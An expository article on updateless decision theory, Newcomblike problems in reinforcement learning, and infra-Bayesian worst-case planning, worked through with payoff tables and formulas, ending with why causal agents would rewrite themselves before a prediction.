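Each policy specifies both choices, so the agent no longer has to guess its other choice and presses green twice. However, it has more options to compare. With two acts and 30 possible observations, UDT 1.0 compares two options at each decision, while UDT 1.1 must compare more than a billion policies.

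### One list of observations and one prior

It seems that choosing the best policy should never be worse than updating. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses policies can always behave as if it had updated on everything it saw, because doing so is one of its available policies, whereas an agent that always updates can't imitate the other policies.

This argument assumes that all policies are functions of the same observations and that the agent scores them with the same prior. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), a short note that writes out both versions of UDT as algorithms, makes this assumption explicit. Specifying a UDT 1.1 agent requires a set of inputs it might receive, a set of mappings from inputs to outputs, and a single function that gives the probability of each possible course of events under each mapping. The agent finds the best mapping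 without using its actual input, and only then looks up its response. Soares and Fallenstein likewise assume that the list of possible observations is given in advance.

If an agent uses one prior throughout, events it now knows didn't happen can still affect its choice. Readers of Nesov's post imagined a second being who pays people for refusing the predictor. Suppose the agent meets this second being with probability *r* and otherwise meets the predictor with the coin. The second being gives the agent $100 if it would refuse the predictor's request for $10. By the prior, paying the predictor is worth (1 − *r*) × $45 and refusing is worth *r* × $100, so paying is better only if *r* is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent uses this calculation even after the predictor has appeared and asked for $10. Its choice can therefore depend on which stage of its life the prior comes from.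 An agent that had already ruled out the second being when it formed its prior would pay.

So far, the agent has had the same opportunities to learn under every policy. But an agent may get evidence under one policy that it would not get under another. Suppose the student is deciding whether to study, and her teacher will tell her whether the exam is easy or hard, but only if she asks. Asking lowers her utility by 0.2. Her policy must now specify whether to ask, what to do after each answer, and what to do if she doesn't ask.

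If she doesn't ask, her best plan is to study, which is worth 0.1. If she asks, her best plan is to study only for a hard exam. That plan was worth 0.45 when the news carried no penalty. Asking now subtracts 0.2, which leaves 0.25, so she should ask.

She can make this comparison because her prior already includes the probability of each answer. She shouldn't score a policy using the beliefs she would have after following it. If she asked and heard "easy", she would value her position at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and if she heard "hard", at 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. She should compare only the average of these, 0.25, with the 0.1 for not asking, because the average uses the same probabilities as the 0.1.

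The comparison therefore becomes harder if her prior has no probabilities for what she might learn, which can happen when she would learn it by thinking for longer. Including "what I would do after learning it" in a policy doesn't help unless she can also estimate how likely each discovery is and what she would gain from it.

Sometimes the evidence itself depends on the agent's policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. If it is empty, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The prior gives these values:

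- One box when B is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes when B is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent with the one-box policy nearly always sees a full box, while an agent with the two-box policy rarely does. Once the agent conditions on seeing a full box, its calculation no longer includes that difference, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better.

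The predictor's rule must refer to a specific observation. If she instead filled box B whenever she expected the agent to take one box, without specifying what the agent sees, an agent that takes one box only when B is empty would prove her wrong every time, so she couldn't be right 99% of the time. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids the contradiction by making the prediction depend on the agent's policy, so that each policy determines the probability that the box is full.

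### Choosing a policy after updating

MacDermott and colleagues show that choosing a policy instead of an act isn't enough if the agent has already updated. Their graphs have one node for the agent's act and another for its decision rule, which in these problems is its policy. The agent can intervene on either node, with or without conditioning on what it has seen.

Write do(*π*) for an intervention on the policy. For an agent that sees a full box B in the transparent problem, the possible calculations are:

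| Calculation | One box when full | Both boxes when full |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an act after updating: *E*[*U* given full, do(*a*)] | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Choose a policy after updating: *E*[*U* given full, do(*π*)] | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Choose a policy without updating: *E*[*U* given do(*π*)] | $990,010 | $11,000 |

In the middle row, the agent compares whole policies, but only in worlds where the box is full. The comparison therefore ignores whether a policy makes a full box more likely. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, if the agent rules out tails before comparing policies, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0.

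MacDermott and colleagues add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which the top two rows recommend different acts, so they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". An agent that acts as it would have committed to act must both choose its policy and stop conditioning on its observation.

An agent can choose one response at a time without updating. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to a single observation, while UDT 1.1 chooses its responses to all possible observations at once, but both use prior probabilities and both pay in counterfactual mugging. So an agent has to decide separately which probabilities to use and how much of its policy to choose at once.

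Whether the agent should count only causal effects is another separate question. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless causal agent, which intervenes on its policy without conditioning on its observation. It takes one box in both the ordinary and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, because its policy causes the prediction. But it defects against its twin, because changing its own policy has no physical effect on the twin's. Neither player has made an observation that the other hasn't, so declining to update makes no difference. To cooperate, the agent must either take its policy as evidence about the twin's or treat both policies as results of the same computation.

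### Evidence about a biased coin

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Demski and colleagues show this by adding evidence to counterfactual mugging. The predictor now uses a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She tosses it several times in front of the agent, then makes the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, she asks for $10 as before.

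Suppose the demonstration suggests that the coin strongly favours heads. Whether the agent should still pay depends on what the predictor imagines when the final toss lands tails.

She might keep the demonstration as it was and ask what the agent would have done if only the final toss had landed heads. Let *h* be the probability of heads on the final toss, given the demonstration. A plan to pay after this demonstration is then worth

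$$
h\times(-10)+(1-h)\times 100 = 100-110h,
$$

which is positive when *h* is below 10/11. With every bias equally likely at the start, *k* heads in *n* tosses give *h* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine heads in nine tosses, *h* is exactly 10/11, and the agent is indifferent. After ten heads in ten tosses, *h* is 11/12, and it should refuse.

Alternatively, the predictor might consider every demonstration the agent could have seen. On tails, she then pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of being willing to pay, averaged over those demonstrations. Take one possible demonstration *e*, with prior probability *P*(*e*). Planning to pay after *e* raises the agent's chance of the reward by *P*(*e*) whenever the final toss lands tails, even if the demonstration was a different one. Tails has a prior probability of one half, so this part of the plan contributes

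$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100\times P(e)\;-\;10\times P(e)\times h
\;=\;P(e)\,(50-10h).
$$

Since *h* can't exceed 1, this is always positive. The agent should pay even if it has just seen a thousand heads in a row.

With ten demonstration tosses, ten heads have a prior probability of 1/11. The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Predictor keeps the demonstration fixed | Predictor averages over demonstrations |
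|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| Pay unless all ten tosses were heads | $45.08 | $41.29 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The exception for ten heads gains about 8 cents if the predictor keeps the demonstration fixed and loses $3.71 if she averages. The prior is the same in both cases, but the recommendations differ because averaging lets a response affect the reward after every demonstration, not only after the one the agent saw.

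### When updating makes no difference

The same idea gives a general rule for when an updateless agent will act as if it had updated. Take any list of observations of which exactly one will occur, and let *φ* be the statement that the agent responds in a certain way to one of them. Demski and colleagues split the expected utility into branches, one for each observation:

$$
E_p(u\mid\varphi)=\sum_{o}p(o\mid\varphi)\,E_p(u\mid\varphi,o).
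$$

Each term is the probability of a branch multiplied by its value. Suppose that the agent has observed *o*₁ and is comparing two responses, *a* and *b*. Write *φₐ* and *φ_b* for the statements that it responds to *o*₁ with *a* and with *b*. If its response changes neither the probability of any branch nor the value of the other branches, every term except the one for *o*₁ cancels. What remains is

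$$
E_p(u\mid\varphi_a)-E_p(u\mid\varphi_b)
= p(o_1)\,\bigl[E_p(u\mid\varphi_a,o_1)-E_p(u\mid\varphi_b,o_1)\bigr].
$$

The expression in brackets is the comparison the agent would make after updating on *o*₁. Multiplying it by the positive number *p*(*o*₁) can't change which response is better, so the agent makes the same choice whether it updates or not.

The earlier examples differ in which of these conditions they satisfy:

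| Problem | What the response changes in other branches |
|---|---|
| Student told that the exam is easy | Nothing |
| Agent asked to pay after heads | Paying raises the value of the tails branch from $0 to $100 |
| Agent that sees a full box B | Taking one box lowers the probability of an empty box from 0.99 to 0.01 |
| Agent that receives a blackmail letter from a perfect predictor | Refusing raises the probability of no letter from 0 to 1 |

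Dai's original post contains a case in which an updateless agent reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Someone draws balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability *s* that the ball will be red, and it scores log *s* if the ball is red and log(1 − *s*) if it is white. By the prior, the first ball is red with probability 1/2. The agent's answer after a red first ball therefore contributes

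$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\tfrac{4}{9}\log s+\tfrac{5}{9}\log(1-s)\Bigr]
$$

to its expected score. The best answer is *s* = 4/9, the proportion of red balls left, which is also what it would say after updating. It never has to rule out the sequences that began with a white ball, because its answer to "the first ball was red" has no effect on its score in those sequences.

The rule also explains the biased coin case. If the predictor keeps the demonstration fixed, the agent's response after one demonstration has no effect after any other, so the agent can act as if it had updated on the demonstration. It still shouldn't update on the final toss, because paying on heads changes what it receives on tails. If the predictor averages over demonstrations, the agent's response after one demonstration affects the reward after all of them, so the agent can't act as if it had updated on the demonstration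 either. An updateless agent may therefore act as if it had updated on some of its evidence but not the rest.

A policy's small effects on other branches usually leave the choice unchanged, but what counts as small depends on how likely the present branch is. For example, an agent that receives a blackmail letter by mistake has far more to lose by refusing than by paying. Refusing is still the better policy if such mistakes are rare enough, because the loss in this branch is then smaller than the policy's benefit in other branches when both are weighted by their prior probabilities.

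Economists use a related condition when they ask whether a person will stick to a plan. Suppose two plans have the same outcomes unless some event occurs, and a person prefers one of them in advance. Her preferences are dynamically consistent if she still prefers it after learning that the event has occurred. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proves results relating this condition to expected utility and Bayesian updating. Paying and refusing in counterfactual mugging have different outcomes on tails, so the condition doesn't apply to them. An agent can therefore satisfy it and still refuse to pay after heads.

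A UDT 1.0 agent's response can also affect the value of other branches without any predictor, because of what the agent believes about itself. Suppose the student hears that the exam is easy and is certain she would make the same choice if it were hard. By the prior, studying is then worth 0.1. Not studying is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.6, because she takes this as a sign that she would also neglect a hard exam. So she studies for the easy exam, and by the same calculation she would study for a hard one. She gets 0.1 on average, but would have got 0.45 by studying only for a hard exam. UDT 1.1 avoids this mistake by comparing complete policies, so she doesn't have to infer from one response what she would do in the other case.

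## Representing and learning an environment that reacts to a policy

So far, the agent has known how its environment responds to it (the predictor's rule, her accuracy and what each policy would earn). An agent that doesn't know this has to learn it, and it can draw the wrong conclusions from experience.

Suppose a manufacturer tests how its self-driving cars should behave by having each car pick a careful or an aggressive style at random every morning. Other drivers can't tell which style a car has picked, so they treat both the same. The careful style leads to slower trips but few enough accidents to make up for it, so the manufacturer makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers learn this, they start cutting in front of the cars and denying them right of way. Trips take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit is lost. The experiment measured the effect of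 driving carefully on a given day, but the manufacturer needed to know the effect of a policy of careful driving.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use this example to introduce a general model of such problems.

### Newcomblike decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards that follow its acts. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's act determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, these probabilities can also depend on the agent's policy. It has five parts:

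- a finite set of states *s*
- a finite set of acts *a*
- a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *π*), which gives the probabilities of the next state
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, *π*), where *s*′ is the next state
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

The policy *π* gives each act a probability in each state, so the agent may randomise. Both functions must be defined even for acts the policy never takes. The model can therefore represent how much someone who was certain to take one box would get by taking both.

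Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and smaller prizes. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills box B with probability *p*:

| Act | Box B full (probability *p*) | Box B empty (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| Both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10*p* + 5 |

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns

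$$
p\times 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p,
$$

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

The predictor here responds to the agent's probabilities and can't foresee the random draw that determines each choice. In most versions of the problem, she predicts the act with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions, and that a learner would then find that taking one box earns more money. They consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone who has a program's source code may know its probabilities without knowing how a given draw will come out.

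### The policies a learner can settle on

A value-based learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of how much reward each act brings. With one state and no weight on later rewards, it performs an act, receives reward *r*, and adjusts its estimate:

$$
Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha r,
$$

where *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It usually chooses the act with the highest estimate but sometimes explores. An *ε-greedy* learner does this by choosing some other act with a small probability *ε*. A *softmax* learner chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/*τ*), where *τ* is a "temperature". It mixes its acts almost evenly when *τ* is high and nearly always takes the best-looking one when *τ* is low. Both kinds of learner usually explore less as time passes.

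Suppose such a learner starts by taking one box 90% of the time in Newcomb's problem. Box B is usually full, so taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14. The learner therefore starts taking both more often. By the time it takes one box only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but taking both still looks better by 5. Although every comparison it made was accurate, the learner ends up always taking both and earning 5, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

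Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if it uses only acts that are optimal given the policy itself. The only policy that passes this test is always taking both boxes. Always taking one box fails because an agent with that policy would gain 5 by taking both when the predictor didn't foresee it. The idea comes from philosophy, where some decision theorists hold that a decision is rational only if the chosen act still looks best after the agent has decided on it.

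Their main theorem concerns learners that explore less and less and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such a learner's policy does converge, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. If the limit included an act that was worse than another, the learner would eventually estimate it to be worse and move away from it.

A learner that stops trying some acts may never get accurate estimates for them. The policy it converges to then only has to be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that the acts the policy uses are equally good given that policy. Any policy that always takes the same act is weakly ratifiable, so a learner can settle on one box if it stops testing the alternative early enough.

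In some problems, the best policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. Suppose an agent chooses the first of two acts with probability *p*. The reward for either act is reduced by 100(*p* − ½)², and the first act always gives 1 more than the second. The best policy sets *p* to 0.505, because the penalty grows quickly as *p* moves away from ½. But a learner with accurate estimates will not keep using both acts, because the first is better whatever *p* is.

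A problem can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Bell and colleagues give a coordination game whose payoffs are proportional to those for the red and green buttons. If the same policy makes both presses, always pressing green and always pressing red are both ratifiable. A learner that starts by pressing red 80% of the time finds that red gives a higher payoff and presses it more often, so experience can lead it into the same mistake as UDT 1.0.

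### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists if the transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it.

They show this with a version of Death in Damascus in which Aleppo is the less dangerous city. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death. If Death finds it, it gets 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *q*, the two acts are worth

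- Damascus: 10*q*
- Aleppo: 5*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 5*q*

These are equal, at about 6.67, when *q* = 2/3. This is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it is also the best one, because the overall value, 20*q* − 15*q*², is highest there.

As its exploration fades, an ε-greedy learner gives nearly all the probability to one city, so it can't keep to this mix. While it mostly goes to Aleppo, it earns about 5 there and nearly 10 on its rare trips to Damascus. It then switches to Damascus, where it earns almost nothing, and Aleppo soon looks better again. Bell and colleagues also derive conditions on how often such a learner can take each act in the long run. If it spreads its exploration evenly and these frequencies settle, the conditions imply that it goes to Aleppo almost all the time and earns about 5.

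In Bell and colleagues' simulations, a softmax learner reliably found the right mixed policy if its temperature fell slowly enough. The temperature after *n* rounds was *n*^(−*c*), so a larger *c* meant faster cooling. The researchers counted the runs in which the learner's estimated value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. This threshold separates the mixed policy, under which Aleppo is worth about 6.67, from always going to Aleppo, under which it is worth 5. They ran 20,000 simulations at each multiple of 0.025 for *c*, and 510,000 at each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the curve of results against *c* had a kink.

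Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax learner's policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem whose only strongly ratifiable policy is to mix the acts evenly. Near that policy, the learner's updates push it away from an even mix. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely doesn't converge if the learner keeps exploring, learns about all acts at the same rate and has a temperature that falls to zero.

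A more familiar problem seems to have the same effect. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, and no policy does better. But paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock, so this policy isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to mix all three moves evenly, which earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 on average, so a learner that converged would do worse than one that always played rock. In five softmax runs, the learner's policy didn't settle. In five ε-greedy runs with *ε* = 0.01, the learner cycled between moves, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges here, but they have no proof.

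These results apply to learners that assign values to acts. A learner that assigned values to whole policies could learn that its policy earns 5 + 5*p* in Newcomb's problem and settle on taking one box. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. But there are usually far more policies than acts, and the environment needs time to react to each policy the learner tries. Bell and colleagues expect practical systems to keep value-based learning and add a way to detect and correct its failures, since most of a car's surroundings respond only to its acts.

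### Environments too complex for the agent to model

Instead of learning values, an agent could start with a list of possible environments and update its probabilities for them. The strongest guarantees for this approach assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is on the list. This assumption is hard to satisfy if the environment contains a predictor who models the agent. As Vanessa Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. The agent therefore takes too much computation to be part of any of its own hypotheses.

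Even an idealised agent with unlimited computing power has this problem. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, an environment that contains another AIXI is not in this class, so AIXI never considers it. AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its acts and observations as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. The paper reports both positive and negative results.

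### Planning for the worst environment in a set

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents that can't describe their environment completely. A hypothesis in this theory may specify some properties of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence comes from a fair coin and leave the other digits open.

Such a hypothesis is a set Ψ of environments with no probabilities assigned to its members. Uncertainty of this kind, where the agent has no grounds for choosing probabilities, is called Knightian. The agent scores each policy by its expected utility in the worst environment for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score:

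$$
\max_{\pi}\;\min_{e\in\Psi}\;E_{\pi,e}[U].
$$

Each environment *e* in the set responds only to the agent's acts. But the agent takes the minimum over the set separately for each policy, so the worst environment can change when the policy does. A set of such environments can therefore represent one that reacts to the agent's policy.

To represent Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the set must contain one environment for each possible prediction. Kosoy and Appel add an artificial rule that gives the agent infinite utility if its action differs from the prediction in that environment.

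| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor were right and takes one box.

The rule works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. In the transparent version, again with a perfect predictor, she leaves B empty if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full. An agent that would have taken only one box then never sees B full, so it can't contradict her prediction. It collects $1,000, which is also the worst case for an agent that would take both, so the theory is indifferent between the two policies.

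If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, box B is full 1% of the time even when she predicts that the agent would take both. An agent that takes one box then has a 1% chance of infinite utility in that environment, so that environment is no longer its worst case. The worst-case values are now $990,010 for the one-box policy and $11,000 for the two-box policy, the same as under the prior in the previous section. A large but finite bonus would also work here, but it could be too small if the chance of contradicting the predictor were tiny.

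The reason to plan this way is that, if the true environment belongs to the set, the agent's policy earns at least its worst-case value, and no other policy has a higher worst-case value. An agent that assumed the best environment would have no such guarantee.

The agent doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable disaster, because it can give ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, each with its own set of environments. For example, it might give 95% to a hypothesis on which life goes on as normal and 5% to one on which anything could happen. If the worst case under the second hypothesis is death whatever the agent does, that hypothesis lowers every policy's score equally and so doesn't affect the choice.

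### An update that keeps the other branches

Ordinary updating can make an agent that plans for the worst case abandon its own plan. For example, a stallholder earns 4 on a normal day, but on some days a wholesaler interrupts her with an offer. If she refuses, she earns 2 that day because of the lost time. If she accepts, she earns 6 if he is honest and 0 if he is a cheat. An honest wholesaler would call on half of all days, and a cheat on one day in a hundred. She has no basis for assigning a probability to his being honest.

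Before the day starts, she compares her two policies:

| Policy | Honest wholesaler | Cheat | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if he calls | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Refuse if he calls | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.98 | 3 |

She plans to accept. The worst environment is the one with the cheat if she accepts and the one with the honest wholesaler if she refuses.

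Now the wholesaler calls. If she updates each environment in the usual way, accepting is worth 6 in one and 0 in the other, and refusing is worth 2 in both. The worst case is 0 if she accepts and 2 if she refuses, so she refuses, even though she had planned to accept.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two extra numbers for each environment. After history *h*, an environment *e* becomes

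$$
\bigl(\lambda,\;e\mid h,\;b\bigr),\qquad
\lambda=P(h),\qquad
b=P(\text{not }h)\,E[U\mid\text{not }h].
$$

Here *λ* is the probability of reaching the present situation, and *e* | *h* describes what happens from now on. The number *b* is the expected utility from situations the agent didn't reach, weighted by their probability. The agent's score for a continuation is *λ* times the continuation's expected utility from now on, plus *b*.

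For the stallholder, *λ* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.5 × 4 = 2 if the wholesaler is honest, so accepting is worth 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5. If he is a cheat, *λ* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, so accepting is worth 0.01 × 0 + 3.96 = 3.96. These values match the table, as do those for refusing, so she still accepts. Her earlier and later selves agree because *λ* and *b* together preserve both parts of the original expected utility.

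She needs both numbers. If she kept *λ* but dropped *b*, accepting would be worth 3 or 0, and refusing would be worth 1 or 0.02. The worst case would be 0 for accepting and 0.02 for refusing, so she would refuse. If the set had only one environment, neither number would affect her choice, because both options would have the same *λ* and the same *b*. She would choose as if she had updated in the usual way.

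The same update makes an agent pay in counterfactual mugging. The set contains one environment in which the predictor expects the agent to pay after heads and one in which she expects it to refuse, with infinite utility for contradicting her. After heads, the agent calculates as follows:

| Environment | *λ* | *b* | Pay now | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts paying | 0.5 | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.5 × (−$10) + $50 = $45 | Infinite |
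| Predicts refusing | 0.5 | 0.5 × $0 = $0 | Infinite | $0 |

The worst case is $45 if the agent pays and $0 if it refuses, the same as before the toss. The agent has updated on heads, but *b* keeps the value of the tails branch.

To compute *λ* and *b*, the agent must know what it would have done in situations it didn't reach, but it doesn't need to know what it will do next. The update also isn't evidence that the earlier self was right, so a stallholder who thinks her morning plan was foolish gets no new reason to accept the offer.

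### Infra-Bayesian agents in experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. They tested it on problems with a single state.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor's accuracy ranges from 50%, which is guessing, to 100%. Taking only the opaque box is better when accuracy is above 55%, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. They gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent also had no Knightian uncertainty, so planning for the worst made no difference. The result shows that an agent that scores whole policies solves the problem if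 it already has the right model.

Another experiment tested planning for the worst. The agent chose repeatedly between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm sometimes cost 1,000 instead. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, while the ordinary Bayesian agents did. *Regret* in the results below is the reward an agent lost compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward:

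| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian agent with the accurate prior. Which agent is preferable therefore depends on how much one trusts the prior.

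A worst-case agent can also ignore evidence that looks useful. In another test, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have continued even if the first arm had given more rewards for a long time, because an adversary could have arranged those rewards to lure it into switching. Aryal and colleagues regard this as correct under Knightian uncertainty, but it's a poor way to behave if past rewards help predict future ones.

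Theoretical work examines when such agents can learn which hypothesis is true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies how an algorithm making repeated choices can limit its expected regret for every hypothesis in a class, when each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) analyzes how much computation this takes when the learner must also discover the set. Learning to respond to a predictor is a further problem. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems, and its regret still grows in proportion to time, so its average regret per step doesn't shrink towards zero.

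### How many numbers the agent must keep

An agent also needs a manageable way to store what it knows about a policy-dependent environment. If the environment can respond to policies in any way, the agent may need a separate entry for each policy. With *k* acts, *m* possible observations at each step and *n* steps, the agent has roughly *m*ⁿ situations to plan for and therefore about *k*^(*m*ⁿ) policies.

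Appel reduces this number with a local linear approximation. The agent starts from its present policy *π* and asks how a small change in the probability of one act, in one situation, would shift the probabilities of observations elsewhere. It then adds up these shifts. For a nearby policy *π*′, the probability of observation *o* after history *h* is approximately

$$
P_{\pi'}(o\mid h)\approx P_\pi(o\mid h)+\sum_{g,\,a}\bigl[\pi'(a\mid g)-\pi(a\mid g)\bigr]\,I(g,a;\,h,o),
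$$

where *g* is a situation in which the agent might change its behaviour, and *I* measures the influence of act *a* in that situation on *o* after *h*. The agent now needs numbers for pairs of situations instead of for whole policies, or about *k* × *m*²ⁿ of them.

A second approximation goes further. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't use every detail of the other branches, only the probability of reaching the present one and the expected utility from the rest. So Appel proposes tracking only how each possible choice affects these two quantities. An agent might believe, for instance, that keeping secrets tends to benefit it overall, without knowing in which situations the benefit arises. This takes about *k* × *m*ⁿ numbers. With two acts and two possible observations per step, the rough counts are:

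| What the agent stores | Formula | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry for every policy | *k*^(*m*ⁿ) | 4.3 billion | About 10³⁰⁸ |
| The influence of each situation on every other | *k* × *m*²ⁿ | 2,048 | 2.1 million |
| The influence of each situation on expected utility | *k* × *m*ⁿ | 64 | 2,048 |

Despite these savings, the linear approximation can be inaccurate, because expected utility can curve even when the probabilities change linearly. In the version of Death in Damascus with a safer Aleppo, the probability that Death goes to Aleppo is exactly *q*, but the agent's expected utility is 20*q* − 15*q*². At *q* = 0.5, this is 6.25 and rises at a rate of 5. The linear approximation gives 6.75 at *q* = 0.6, where the true value is 6.6, and 8.75 at *q* = 1, where the true value is 5.

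The approximation can also point in the wrong direction when two choices need to change together. Suppose the agent facing the red and green buttons presses green with probability 0.2 on each turn. Raising that probability on one turn alone lowers its expected payoff at a rate of $2 per unit of probability, so the approximation favours red on both turns. Following it leads the agent away from the $10 for pressing green twice, because the approximation adds the effects of changing each turn alone.

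Even the smallest count in the table still grows exponentially with the number of steps. The count would grow much more slowly if the agent could sort its situations into a modest number of groups and treat those in each group alike, but Appel has no principled way to choose the groups.

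## Why causal and evidential agents would change themselves

An agent that knows how its environment responds to its policy can work out whether a different policy would serve it better. If they can also rewrite themselves, causal and evidential agents will sometimes choose to abandon their own decision theories.

### A rewrite before the prediction

A causal agent that learns of Newcomb's predictor before the predictor examines it would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer. But it would want to take one box only in some cases of Newcomb's problem, not all of them.

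Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Wednesday. One predictor examined it on Monday and has already filled her boxes. Another will examine it on Thursday, and it will choose from both pairs of boxes on Friday. Nothing it does on Wednesday can affect Monday's prediction, and it gives Monday's box B a 1% chance of being full. It can compare four successors:

| Successor takes only box B from | Value by CDT on Wednesday | Average winnings of such agents |
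|---|---|---|
| Neither predictor | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Thursday's predictor | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both predictors | $1,000,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Monday's predictor | $21,000 | $1,001,000 |

The last column assumes that Monday's predictor foresaw the rewrite with her usual accuracy. The agent picks the successor that takes one box on Thursday's offer and two on Monday's. Yudkowsky and Soares write that CDT recommends dropping CDT for future dilemmas and keeping it for those already under way. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein note that if someone can reprogram an agent after copying it, CDT recommends making the agent defect against its copy.

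The two offers have the same prizes and equally accurate predictors, so this mixed agent treats them differently only because of a date. Agents that ignore the date win $979,000 more on average. A causal theorist can still defend the mixed agent, since refusing Monday's extra $1,000 would not fill Monday's box.

A blackmailer can exploit a causal agent if she obtained its code before it could rewrite itself. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost her and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she is sure that the agent will pay. From the agent's original code, she can work out how it will rewrite itself and whether the result would pay. The causal agent treats her prediction as beyond its influence. If she releases the virus, a successor that refuses to pay loses at least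 $50 million more than one that pays, and if she doesn't, refusing gains nothing. The agent therefore remains willing to pay, so she releases the virus.

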